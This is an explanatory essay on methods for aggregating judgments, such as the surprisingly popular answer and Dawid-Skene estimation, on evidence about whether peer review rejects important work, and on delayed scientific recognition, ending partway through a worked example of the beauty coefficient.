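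Following the more confident person still makes sense for ordinary questions, because most people get most of them right. The experiments also provide little evidence about people whose confidence comes from evidence others don't have, such as a chemist who has just run the decisive test. But a novice who hears two confident people usually can't tell where their confidence comes from.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

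*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. The method picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives figures for an idealised version. Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes and expect 90 per cent of others to say the same. The other 40 per cent say no, but they know the mistake is common and expect 60 per cent to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

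0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.

Only 60 per cent say "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" gets 40 per cent of the votes, more than the predicted 22 per cent, so the method selects "no".

The general argument compares the actual world with an imaginary one in which the other answer is true. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 90 per cent of people would say yes. Since it isn't, 60 per cent do. People who know both figures, but aren't certain which world they live in, will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The actual yes vote is 60 per cent, so yes gets fewer votes than predicted. With two possible answers, the true one always gets more votes than predicted, provided people reason this way and some of them vote for the other answer.

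Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence ratings cannot replace the predictions, however many people take part. They modeled two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The models differ in people's prior beliefs and in how often people would say yes in each possible world.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
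| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would have no way of telling the questions apart.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Everyone must agree on how the vote would split under each possible answer and must calculate probabilities correctly. People's private evidence must be independent once the truth is fixed, and the crowd must be very large. The method still works if people simply predict the vote as though the answer they think more likely were true, as in the Philadelphia example. If some find the prediction too hard and say 50 per cent, the result moves closer to the majority's answer. However, if the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong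 too.

The method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote in its original tests, which covered 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of modern art. The reduction was largest for state capitals (48 per cent) and smaller for general knowledge (14 per cent).

The art prices show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters. Most people know that works worth over $30,000 are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and the vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Under the surprisingly popular method, about a quarter of the votes was enough to judge a work expensive.

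### Later tests

Predictions of future events have been a harder test. In a study of American football, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable tried to predict the winners of 256 games. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* corrected a coding error, which lowered the method's score from 174 correct predictions to 170 and put it slightly behind the majority view of media experts.

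Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three preregistered studies for *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). In the first two, they also gave participants a knowledge quiz and analysed the best scorers separately. They compared the results with forecasts by FiveThirtyEight, a website that uses statistical models.

| Forecasts | Majority right | Surprisingly popular answer right | FiveThirtyEight right |
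|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, best quiz scorers | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, best quiz scorers | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The gains over a majority vote are too small to be convincing. Among the best quiz scorers, the method got two or three more football games right than the majority, out of 216. The results also depended on how the researchers identified knowledgeable people. Among those who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method was right in 71.8 per cent of races and the majority in 77.3 per cent.

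One likely reason for the weaker results is that nobody knows a fact that settles next Sunday's game, the way knowing that Harrisburg is the capital settles the Philadelphia question. Small errors in people's predictions of how others will answer can then change which team the method picks. Before a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22 per cent of Lee and colleagues' participants picked the Browns, while on average they expected 20 per cent to do so. The method therefore picked the Browns, but the Steelers won.

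People who want a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring rule that rewards accurate predictions as well as surprisingly popular answers.

### Who predicts the crowd best?

The same predictions can help identify knowledgeable people. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) divide people by their answer to a true-or-false question and adopt the answer of the side that better predicted the whole group's average estimate. In a large group, this gives the right answer whenever people who are right also tend to be better at predicting others.

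They tried the rule on data that Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) had collected for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. On 50 questions about state capitals, the majority was wrong 24 times, the surprisingly popular answer 7 times and the new rule twice. On 500 statements about school science, the majority was wrong 114 times, the surprisingly popular answer 81 times and the new rule 79 times. State capitals suit the rule unusually well, because anyone who knows that the capital of Illinois is Springfield can easily guess that others will say Chicago. In science, someone can know the right answer but not know why others get it wrong.

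Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, instead weight each person by the gap between her own probability and the average she expects from others. Someone who says 90 per cent and expects others to say 50 gets four times the weight of someone who says 60 and expects 50. They reason that a large gap reveals information that others lack. On the 500 science statements, an adjusted version scored about 6 points higher than a simple average on a scale from 0 to 100. But a crank who is certain of his theory and knows that nobody shares it also gets a large weight, so the method works only if most people with unusual opinions have good reasons for them.

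### Estimating the judges and the answers together

If a hospital knew the right diagnoses, it could grade its doctors, and if it knew how good the doctors were, it could combine their opinions into better diagnoses. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both when it knows neither. A common way to run the calculation is:

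1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Compare each judge's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the judge errs.
3. Work out the probable answers again, giving more weight to judges who seem to err less.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

As *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) explains, the model usually has separate error rates for each true answer. It can therefore tell a doctor who misses cancers from one who raises false alarms.

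Unlike a majority vote, this method can side with a minority. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds of her answer by 9. Five independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time multiply the odds of theirs by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The one good judge therefore outweighs five mediocre ones, but not six.

A case with three judges shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, whatever the true answer, and err independently. Ann and Ben will agree on 74 per cent of questions, Ann and Cleo on 66 per cent, and Ben and Cleo on 62 per cent. A novice who knows only these three figures can use the earlier formula, which also says that 2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). For the three pairs, 2*A* − 1 is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ann this gives

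(2*p* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2*p* − 1 is either 0.8, which means Ann is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 and Cleo 70, or −0.8, which means Ann is right 10 per cent of the time, Ben 20 and Cleo 30. Both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement, so no amount of further data of this kind would show which is correct.

Researchers therefore have to add an assumption. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), a typical one is that the judges' average accuracy is at least one half. This is essentially Kurvers and colleagues' condition. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, under suitable conditions, one version of the method accurately estimates both the judges' abilities and the answers.

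*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the model's key assumption is that judges are conditionally independent given the true answer. If seven out of ten doctors learned the same outdated rule, they will agree with each other on the cases it covers, and the model will tend to rate them as accurate and the three who know better as careless. Using the correlations between judges can still improve on simple counting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used them to combine the answers of several language models without knowing the right answers, and consistently did better than a majority vote.

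### When the field is wrong

Many breakthroughs consist of being right about something on which most of the field is wrong, and methods based on agreement are least reliable on those questions, even if the field is right most of the time. In an invented example, researchers face 100 yes-or-no questions. Their colleagues are right 80 per cent of the time on 80 ordinary questions, and 30 per cent of the time on the 20 questions where the field is mistaken. Overall, the colleagues are right on 70 per cent of the questions, well above half.

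| | Right on the 80 ordinary questions | Right on the 20 others | Right overall | Agrees with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional researcher | 85% | 30% | 74% | 68% |
| Original researcher | 80% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The original researcher is the better judge overall and far better where the field is mistaken, yet she agrees with her colleagues less. This doesn't contradict the formula, which assumes that a judge's chance of being right is the same whether or not the others are right. That assumption fails here because the conventional researcher errs on the same questions as everyone else. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can mislead when correlations differ systematically between groups of people or questions, though they found no sign of this in their four datasets, none of which came from the frontier of a science.

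The surprisingly popular method is more promising because it doesn't assume that the majority is usually right. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (McCoy and Prelec, 2023) extended it to also estimate people's expertise over several questions, without favouring those who agree with the majority. Reviewers on a panel are in a similar position to the art professionals. They all know that few proposals lead to anything remarkable, so a majority may almost never call one remarkable, even when many of them see its promise. Asking reviewers to predict each other's votes could correct for this.

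The method would work less well for a discovery that almost nobody yet understands. If 3 per cent of a field believe a fringe theory and their colleagues guess 1 per cent, the theory is surprisingly popular, whether or not it is true. If one specialist in a thousand has found the right answer, her support is 0.1 per cent, and nobody can predict votes precisely enough for that to count as a surprise. She would have to persuade some of her colleagues before the method could pick out her answer.

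## How often does peer review turn away important work?

A researcher who is right where most of her field is wrong must first persuade some of her colleagues, usually including those who review her papers and grant proposals. At a journal, an editor reads each manuscript and either rejects it straight away (a *desk rejection*) or asks a few researchers in the field to assess it before deciding. At a funding agency, a panel of researchers scores the proposals, and the agency usually funds the best-scoring ones until its money runs out.

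Journals have rejected some papers that later became famous. In *How Are the Mighty Fallen* (1994), Joshua Gans and George Shepherd collected rejections that leading economists received. Three journals turned down George Akerlof's paper on the market for used cars before a fourth published it in 1970, and it later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Juan Miguel Campanario has collected similar cases from the natural sciences.

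These collections prove that reviewers and editors sometimes reject excellent work, but they can't show how often. Fifty rejected classics would be a terrible record if a field had produced 100 classics, and a very good one if it had produced 5,000. The collections leave out classics that journals accepted at once, since an easy acceptance is rarely interesting enough to retell, and this makes reviewers look worse than they are. But they also miss important papers whose authors gave up after a rejection, because nobody ever learned that those papers were important, so some of the reviewers' mistakes go uncounted. To estimate a rate, researchers have to follow every manuscript a journal received, including the ones it rejected.

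### The fourteen most cited papers

Journals rarely let outsiders see what they have rejected. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, obtained records of 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. These journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts, and 808 of the 1,008 eventually appeared in some journal. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) gives 757 as the number published elsewhere, which would bring the total to 819, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

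On average, the journals chose well. The 62 accepted papers received more citations than those published elsewhere, and manuscripts rejected after review received more than those rejected without review. In *What does peer review know?*, a survey of this research, Clancy reports that higher reviewer scores were weakly associated with more citations among 89 manuscripts that the journals reviewed and then rejected. Among 40 that they reviewed and accepted, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

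However, the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them out for review. Siler and colleagues worried that peer review is ill suited to recognising the most important research, and news reports treated the rejections as a spectacular failure.

It is less spectacular than it sounds, because the journals accepted so little. Suppose they had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 808. They would have caught about one of the top 14 on average, and the probability of missing them all would have been

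(746/808) × (745/807) × … × (733/795) ≈ 0.32.

A lottery would therefore have rejected all 14 of the most cited papers about one time in three. Clancy also notes that the journals accepted the 15th most cited paper. That was the only one of the top 15 they accepted, and a random draw would have included 1.15 of them on average.

The same calculation can show how much skill the result rules out. The table gives the approximate chance of a record this poor if the journals had been more likely to accept a top paper than an ordinary one.

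| Chance of accepting a top paper | Misses all of the top 14 | Accepts at most one of the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for any paper (7.7%) | 32% | 68% |
| Twice as high | 10% | 31% |
| Three times as high | 3% | 11% |
| Five times as high | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The study provides no evidence that the journals could spot the very best papers, and its results would be unlikely if they were very good at it. They may still have had a modest ability to do so, and the study doesn't show that they did worse than chance.

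The 12 desk rejections are also close to the expected number. According to Physics Today, the editors had rejected 722 of the 946 unsuccessful manuscripts at the desk, or about 76 per cent. At that rate, about 11 of 14 rejected papers would be desk rejections. Editors at other selective journals also reject most submissions before review. An analysis of more than 110,000 submissions, described by the University of Vermont, found that the share was about 80 per cent at *Science* and more than 70 per cent at *Science Advances*.

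### What editors are trying to choose

A journal may have good reasons to reject a paper that later becomes famous. Replying to Siler and colleagues as executive editor of the *BMJ*, Bloom (2014) wrote in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that the journal's research editors look for work that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership, and do not aim to pick the most cited papers. She also separated two jobs that people tend to confuse, the specialists' job of checking whether a study was done properly and supports its conclusions, and the editors' job of choosing papers that suit their readers.

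*BMJ* editors weren't good at predicting citations when they tried. In *Evaluation of Editors’ Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues asked ten editors to place 530 manuscripts in one of four categories, from no citations to more than the journal's average. Nine of the ten chose the right category for no more than half of the manuscripts. About 57 per cent of the published papers fell below the *BMJ* average, so an editor who always predicted below-average citations would have done better than most of the ten.

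Their predictions still tended to be higher for papers that later received more citations, and the papers that the *BMJ* accepted had a median of 12 citations, compared with 5 for those it rejected. The test was also hard because it used only manuscripts that had passed the initial editorial screening and gone to reviewers, which removed many of the easy cases.

Reviewers may not be looking for influence either. Clancy describes a study by Misha Teplitskiy and Von Bakanic of 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. Reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with later citations. Most of their comments were general impressions or concerned the soundness of the argument. Only about 6 per cent of the negative comments were about the choice of topic, although topic probably has a large effect on how often a paper is cited.

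### Economics papers and ecology papers

As Clancy reports, David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed about 30,000 submissions to four top economics journals between roughly 2004 and 2013. Economists usually post drafts of their papers online before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could count citations even for rejected papers. The better the reviewers' recommendations, the more likely a paper was to end up among the 2 per cent with the most citations. That top 2 per cent contains hundreds of papers, whereas Siler and colleagues had only 14. Card and DellaVigna's results are therefore stronger evidence than the medical study's about whether reviewers can recognise outstanding work at all, at least in economics.

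A third study covered many more journals but relied on authors' memories. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked more than 52,000 authors who had published in 146 ecology journals where they had sent each paper before it was published, and received usable histories for 10,580 papers. At the average journal, manuscripts that later matched the citations of its most-cited tenth of papers were 23 per cent as likely as other manuscripts to be rejected without review, and 41 per cent as likely to be rejected after review.

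Paine and Fox also counted mistaken rejections. Of the rejected manuscripts that were later published in a less prominent journal, 3.8 per cent were cited more than the median paper in the journal that had turned them down. Of all rejected manuscripts, 9.2 per cent became "high-impact" papers, meaning they ranked in the top tenth of the journal that eventually published them. The researchers call both figures low.

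About a tenth of the papers in any journal belong to its top tenth by definition, so the 9.2 per cent means that the rejected papers did about as well as the others in their new journals. One would expect this if editors had mostly sent them to the right level. The 3.8 per cent is a better measure of mistakes, but it omits papers that no journal in the database published. Authors also seem to have under-reported rejections. At the five journals that supplied their own figures, the rejection rates calculated from the survey were only 58 to 71 per cent of the true ones.

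### Acceptance itself brings citations

All these comparisons share a weakness, which is that the journal a paper appears in can affect how often it is cited. A paper in *The Lancet* reaches more readers than the same paper in a minor journal, and Paine and Fox note that authors disproportionately cite articles from prominent journals. Even if a journal picked papers at random, the ones it accepted could therefore receive more citations than the ones it rejected. Rejected papers also appear later, sometimes after authors have improved them in response to the reviews, which could bias the comparison in the other direction.

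The counts of mistakes in ecology will therefore miss some mistaken rejections. A rejected manuscript usually moves to a less prominent journal, as 78 per cent did in Paine and Fox's survey, and there it is less likely to be cited as often as papers in the journal that rejected it. The medical journals' record also becomes slightly worse. If publication in *The Lancet* attracts citations, 62 papers accepted at random would have had more than their fair share of places in the top 14, and the chance of missing all 14 would have been less than one in three.

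Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only papers that received the same decision. Card and DellaVigna found that among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations. The journal's prestige can't explain this, since none of these papers were published there. Siler and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in 89 manuscripts that were reviewed and rejected.

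But this solution makes reviewers look less skilful than they are. If a conference accepts only the papers with the best scores, those scores will be similar, and small differences in score predict little. Suppose that, across all submissions, scores and later citations (on a suitable scale) follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.3. If the conference accepts the top 23 per cent by score, the correlation among accepted papers will be only about 0.15.

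*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) probably has this problem. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and seven years later they looked up how often other researchers had cited the submitted papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The near-zero correlation counts against strong foresight by reviewers, but a modest correlation across all submissions could have shrunk to nearly zero among the accepted papers alone.

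### Grants that nobody was supposed to fund

The confound is even worse with grants, because a rejected project may never happen. Danielle Li and Leila Agha dealt with this in 2015 by studying only successful applications. They followed more than 130,000 projects funded between 1980 and 2008 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Reviewers had given each project a percentile score.

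A score about 10 points worse went with about 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. The comparison is between applicants with similar publication records, career stages and institutions, so reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV. The link was stronger for the most cited work, with 19 per cent fewer papers in the top 1 per cent for citations.

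The best-scored proposals were about twice as likely to lead to a one-in-a-thousand paper as proposals at the 10th percentile, but Clancy would have expected a larger ratio from accurate reviewers. In a reanalysis, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall argued that the scores predict nothing outside the top few per cent. Clancy suspects that the two teams disagree because they treated citation counts differently. A few projects with enormous numbers of citations can dominate an analysis of the raw counts, so he prefers Li and Agha's method, which reduces their influence.

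None of this shows what the rejected proposals would have achieved, but the US stimulus bill of 2009 provided some evidence. The NIH used $1.7 billion of the money to fund projects that it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with the ones funded in the usual way. A normal project had a 7 per cent chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5 per cent of all papers from these grants, and a stimulus project had a 4 per cent chance.

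The reviewers had therefore ranked the two groups correctly. But the projects that would have missed out were still more than half as likely as the others to produce a highly cited paper, so in a normal year the NIH must be turning away a good deal of important work. Much of this loss is unavoidable on a limited budget. The stimulus projects were probably among the better rejects, though, so the 4 per cent can't be applied to everything the NIH turns down.

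### Two committees judge the same papers

Citations are a disputed measure of quality, so some conference organisers have tested reviewers without using them. Computer science conferences publish full papers and serve much the same purpose as journals in other fields. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions to NeurIPS and sent each to two separate committees. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, with more than five times as many submissions. The reviewers that year didn't know that the papers they were reviewing had also gone to a second committee. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 results.

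| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The 23 per cent disagreement rate understates how often the committees disagreed about accepted papers, because most of their agreement was about papers to reject. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6 per cent. If NeurIPS had repeated the process with new reviewers, about half of its programme would have been different. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9 per cent chance of acceptance by the other.

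The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a special mention, and the other recommended 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also depend on how many people a paper might interest, which is partly a matter of taste. They estimate that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, but that NeurIPS could have accepted about a third of its submissions, instead of a quarter, without making its decisions more arbitrary.

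Some disagreements were over close decisions. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent if one excludes cases in which a committee had marked its decision as borderline and a small change would have brought it into line with the other committee's. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to differences of opinion between individual reviewers. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part due to the reviewer's general generosity, and a part due to that reviewer's own view of the paper. After correcting for generosity, they found that the shared and individual parts were almost equally large. In their simulation of a conference with three such reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on a little over 60 per cent of accepted papers. The real committees agreed on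 about 50 per cent, which is within the margin of error for such a small experiment.

More careful reviewing might not remove these differences, because people who know a paper very well also disagree about it. In a survey at the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. The co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

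The NeurIPS experiments give the best available estimate of how often good work is rejected by chance. If an important paper resembles the average accepted one, a committee will reject it about half the time. But consistency isn't the same as accuracy, and Cortes and Lawrence observe that two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. The experiments don't show whether committees agree more often on important papers than on ordinary ones, or whether they consistently reject the important ones.

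Bad luck does less damage when authors can try again. If each committee has a one in two chance of accepting a paper, and the decisions are independent, the paper has a 7 in 8 chance of being accepted within three attempts. Many authors do try again. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* cites a study of a radiation oncology journal in which 71.7 per cent of the rejected manuscripts had appeared elsewhere within a few years. Clancy notes that none of the highly cited papers in Siler and colleagues' study took more than 500 days to find a publisher. Rejection delayed these papers and moved them to less prominent journals, but a researcher whose grant proposal is rejected may not be able to do the work at all.

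### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

A prejudice against unfamiliar ideas would hurt potential breakthroughs most, whereas random mistakes hurt all good papers equally. A second set of reviewers would also share the prejudice. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested for this prejudice by running a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers gave each of 142 evaluators 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

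A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. Proposals therefore scored higher when they linked topics that no one had linked before.

The most novel proposals received lower scores. In the main analysis, the most novel proposal had a predicted score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. But the relationship was not linear. Scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. The evaluators seem to have preferred moderate originality.

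The experiment randomised only who read which proposal, so this result is not experimental proof of a bias against novelty. Nobody can change how novel a proposal is while leaving everything else about it unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the topic, the length of the proposal and the author's publications and citations, and further controls hardly changed the result. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have worse prospects on average. If so, an evaluator who marks them down would be forecasting sensibly, though rejecting them all might still be a mistake if a few would lead to something extraordinary.

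The randomisation allowed a firmer conclusion about expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and the closest pairings scored about one point lower than the most distant. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. This matters when a panel includes specialists for some proposals but not for others, because a proposal can lose its place just because a specialist scored it. In a simulation, using only the evaluators closest to each proposal changed the average proposal's rank by more than 30 places out of 150.

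Li and Agha's results are evidence against a general bias towards safe projects. Among NIH grants, a score about 10 points worse went with 22 per cent fewer papers in the top 0.1 per cent for citations, a larger drop than for citations in general. If reviewers had marked down ambitious proposals, good scores should have predicted steady, unremarkable output better than great successes. But highly cited papers aren't always novel, and the study covered only funded projects. If reviewers had scored the strangest proposals too low to be funded, those proposals would be missing from the data.

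## Why is some important work recognised late?

Most good papers that a journal rejects soon appear elsewhere, but publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them. Some important work went unused for decades after it was published, which researchers call *delayed recognition*.

Some important work is recognised late because scientists resist it, a cause the sociologist Bernard Barber described in a 1961 paper. He complained in the subtitle, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg quoted in *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004), that religious and ideological resistance had received much more scrutiny than resistance by scientists. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), Barber gave examples of scientists resisting ideas that contradicted the science of the day, and thought that specialisation and the discoverer's social standing also played a part. In 1970 Stephen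 Cole found that a paper's reception depends on its quality and, to some extent, on its author's reputation.

### Discoveries that nobody could use

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent thought scientists could neglect a discovery even if they had nothing against it or its author. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), he called a discovery *premature* if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

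His main example is the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues that DNA can transfer a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Geneticists knew about the finding and discussed it, but did little with it for eight years. At a 1950 symposium on the first 50 years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to the finding, and he doubted that Avery's material was pure DNA.

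Biologists at the time thought that the four building blocks of DNA repeated in a fixed order. If so, DNA could not carry hereditary information any more than starch could. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four blocks differ between species, so DNA might not be so repetitive. Two years later Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, most of the viral DNA goes in and most of the protein stays outside. Within months, geneticists were speculating about a genetic code.

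The timing fits Stent's explanation. But Hershey and Chase had also supplied independent evidence, so geneticists in 1952 had more reason to believe the conclusion as well as a better idea of what to do with it.

Stent took another example from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who between 1914 and 1916 published a theory of how gases stick to solids. Polanyi had strong experimental evidence, but his theory assumed that gas molecules don't affect each other as they stick, which seemed impossible if the forces were electrical. A new theory of molecular forces made his results conceivable only in the 1930s, and scientists didn't rediscover Polanyi's theory until the 1950s. Polanyi believed that defending it any longer would have ended his career.

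Polanyi still thought his critics had behaved properly. He argued that scientists need a shared view of nature to work together, and that they have to presume evidence against it is wrong, because it usually is. According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent similarly suggested that scientists are right to ignore premature claims. This policy prevents a lot of wasted effort, but it also means that scientists will sometimes ignore someone like Polanyi for decades.

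### Was Mendel ignored?

In the popular story, Gregor Mendel discovered the laws of heredity by crossing pea plants, and nobody noticed until three botanists rediscovered his work in 1900. Stent considered this another premature discovery. Biologists in the 1860s were not used to statistics and could not connect Mendel's hereditary units to anything they knew about anatomy. By 1900, biologists had seen chromosomes divide.

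The sociologist Augustine Brannigan found in *The Reification of Mendel* (1979) that several authors had cited Mendel before 1900. A German book on plant hybrids from 1881 cited his pea experiments 15 times and mentioned the constant numerical proportions Mendel believed he had found. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* listed him among researchers on hybrids. A student in St Petersburg, I. Schmalhausen, apparently understood Mendel's reasoning about the ratios in 1874.

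Most of these readers thought Mendel had confirmed the familiar idea that the descendants of hybrids tend to return to the parental forms. Brannigan argues that this was a fair reading, because Mendel was himself asking whether hybrids could give rise to new species. The work became revolutionary only when biologists were instead asking how variation passes from one generation to the next.

A quarrel over priority helped to make Mendel famous. Hugo de Vries published the law of segregation in 1900 without mentioning Mendel in his first article. Carl Correns, who had reached the same result but published later, promptly named the law after Mendel, which meant that de Vries hadn't been first either. In 1901, de Vries wrote that Mendel's pattern was an exception to the general rule of crossing.

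If Brannigan is right, Mendel's case is a poor example of scientists rejecting the answer to a question they were asking. Someone could still have drawn more from his ratios before 1900, as Schmalhausen's thesis suggests.

### How often does it happen?

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, tried to replace such stories with counts. In *More Delayed Recognition* (1990), he looked for papers with no more than 10 citations a year at age 10 and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 of the 750 most cited papers in his database qualified, or nearly 3 per cent. The test was lenient, because a paper cited ten times a year already has some recognition.

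In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) used a stricter definition, counting only papers that were rarely cited for five years and then heavily cited over the next fifteen. They found 60 among 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 in 10,000, and concluded that scientists cite nearly all significant research within three to five years.

That figure makes delay look rarer than it is among important papers, because most of the 450,000 would never be important. If one paper in 100 eventually becomes highly cited, the 60 delayed papers were about 1.3 per cent of the highly cited ones. That share is still small, which supports their conclusion.

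In the same year, Anthony van Raan (2004) gave the phenomenon its popular name in *Sleeping Beauties in science*. A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts a lot of attention, and its *prince* is the author who first draws attention to it. Van Raan wanted to answer scientists who defended their uncited papers in research evaluations by saying they were ahead of their time, a habit he called the "Mendel syndrome".

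He measured how long each paper went with few or no citations, how many it received in that period, and how many it received in the four years afterwards. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 48 received at most 10 citations in ten years and then more than 20 in the next four. According to his fitted formula, papers that go twice as long with so few citations are about 6.5 times rarer, and papers that later receive twice as many citations are almost 100 times rarer.

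His most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans that nobody else cited for ten years. Joseph Polchinski then rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

Mir and Ausloos found that Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition also drew few citations, with only 10 from other researchers in its first 25 years. Its publication in a magazine that Garfield owned may have contributed to the low count.

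### The beauty coefficient

These counts depend on where the researcher sets the thresholds. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a *beauty coefficient*. They plot its citations per year and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, they take the shortfall below the line and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient is the sum:

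*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 10 citations in its first five years.

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 0 |

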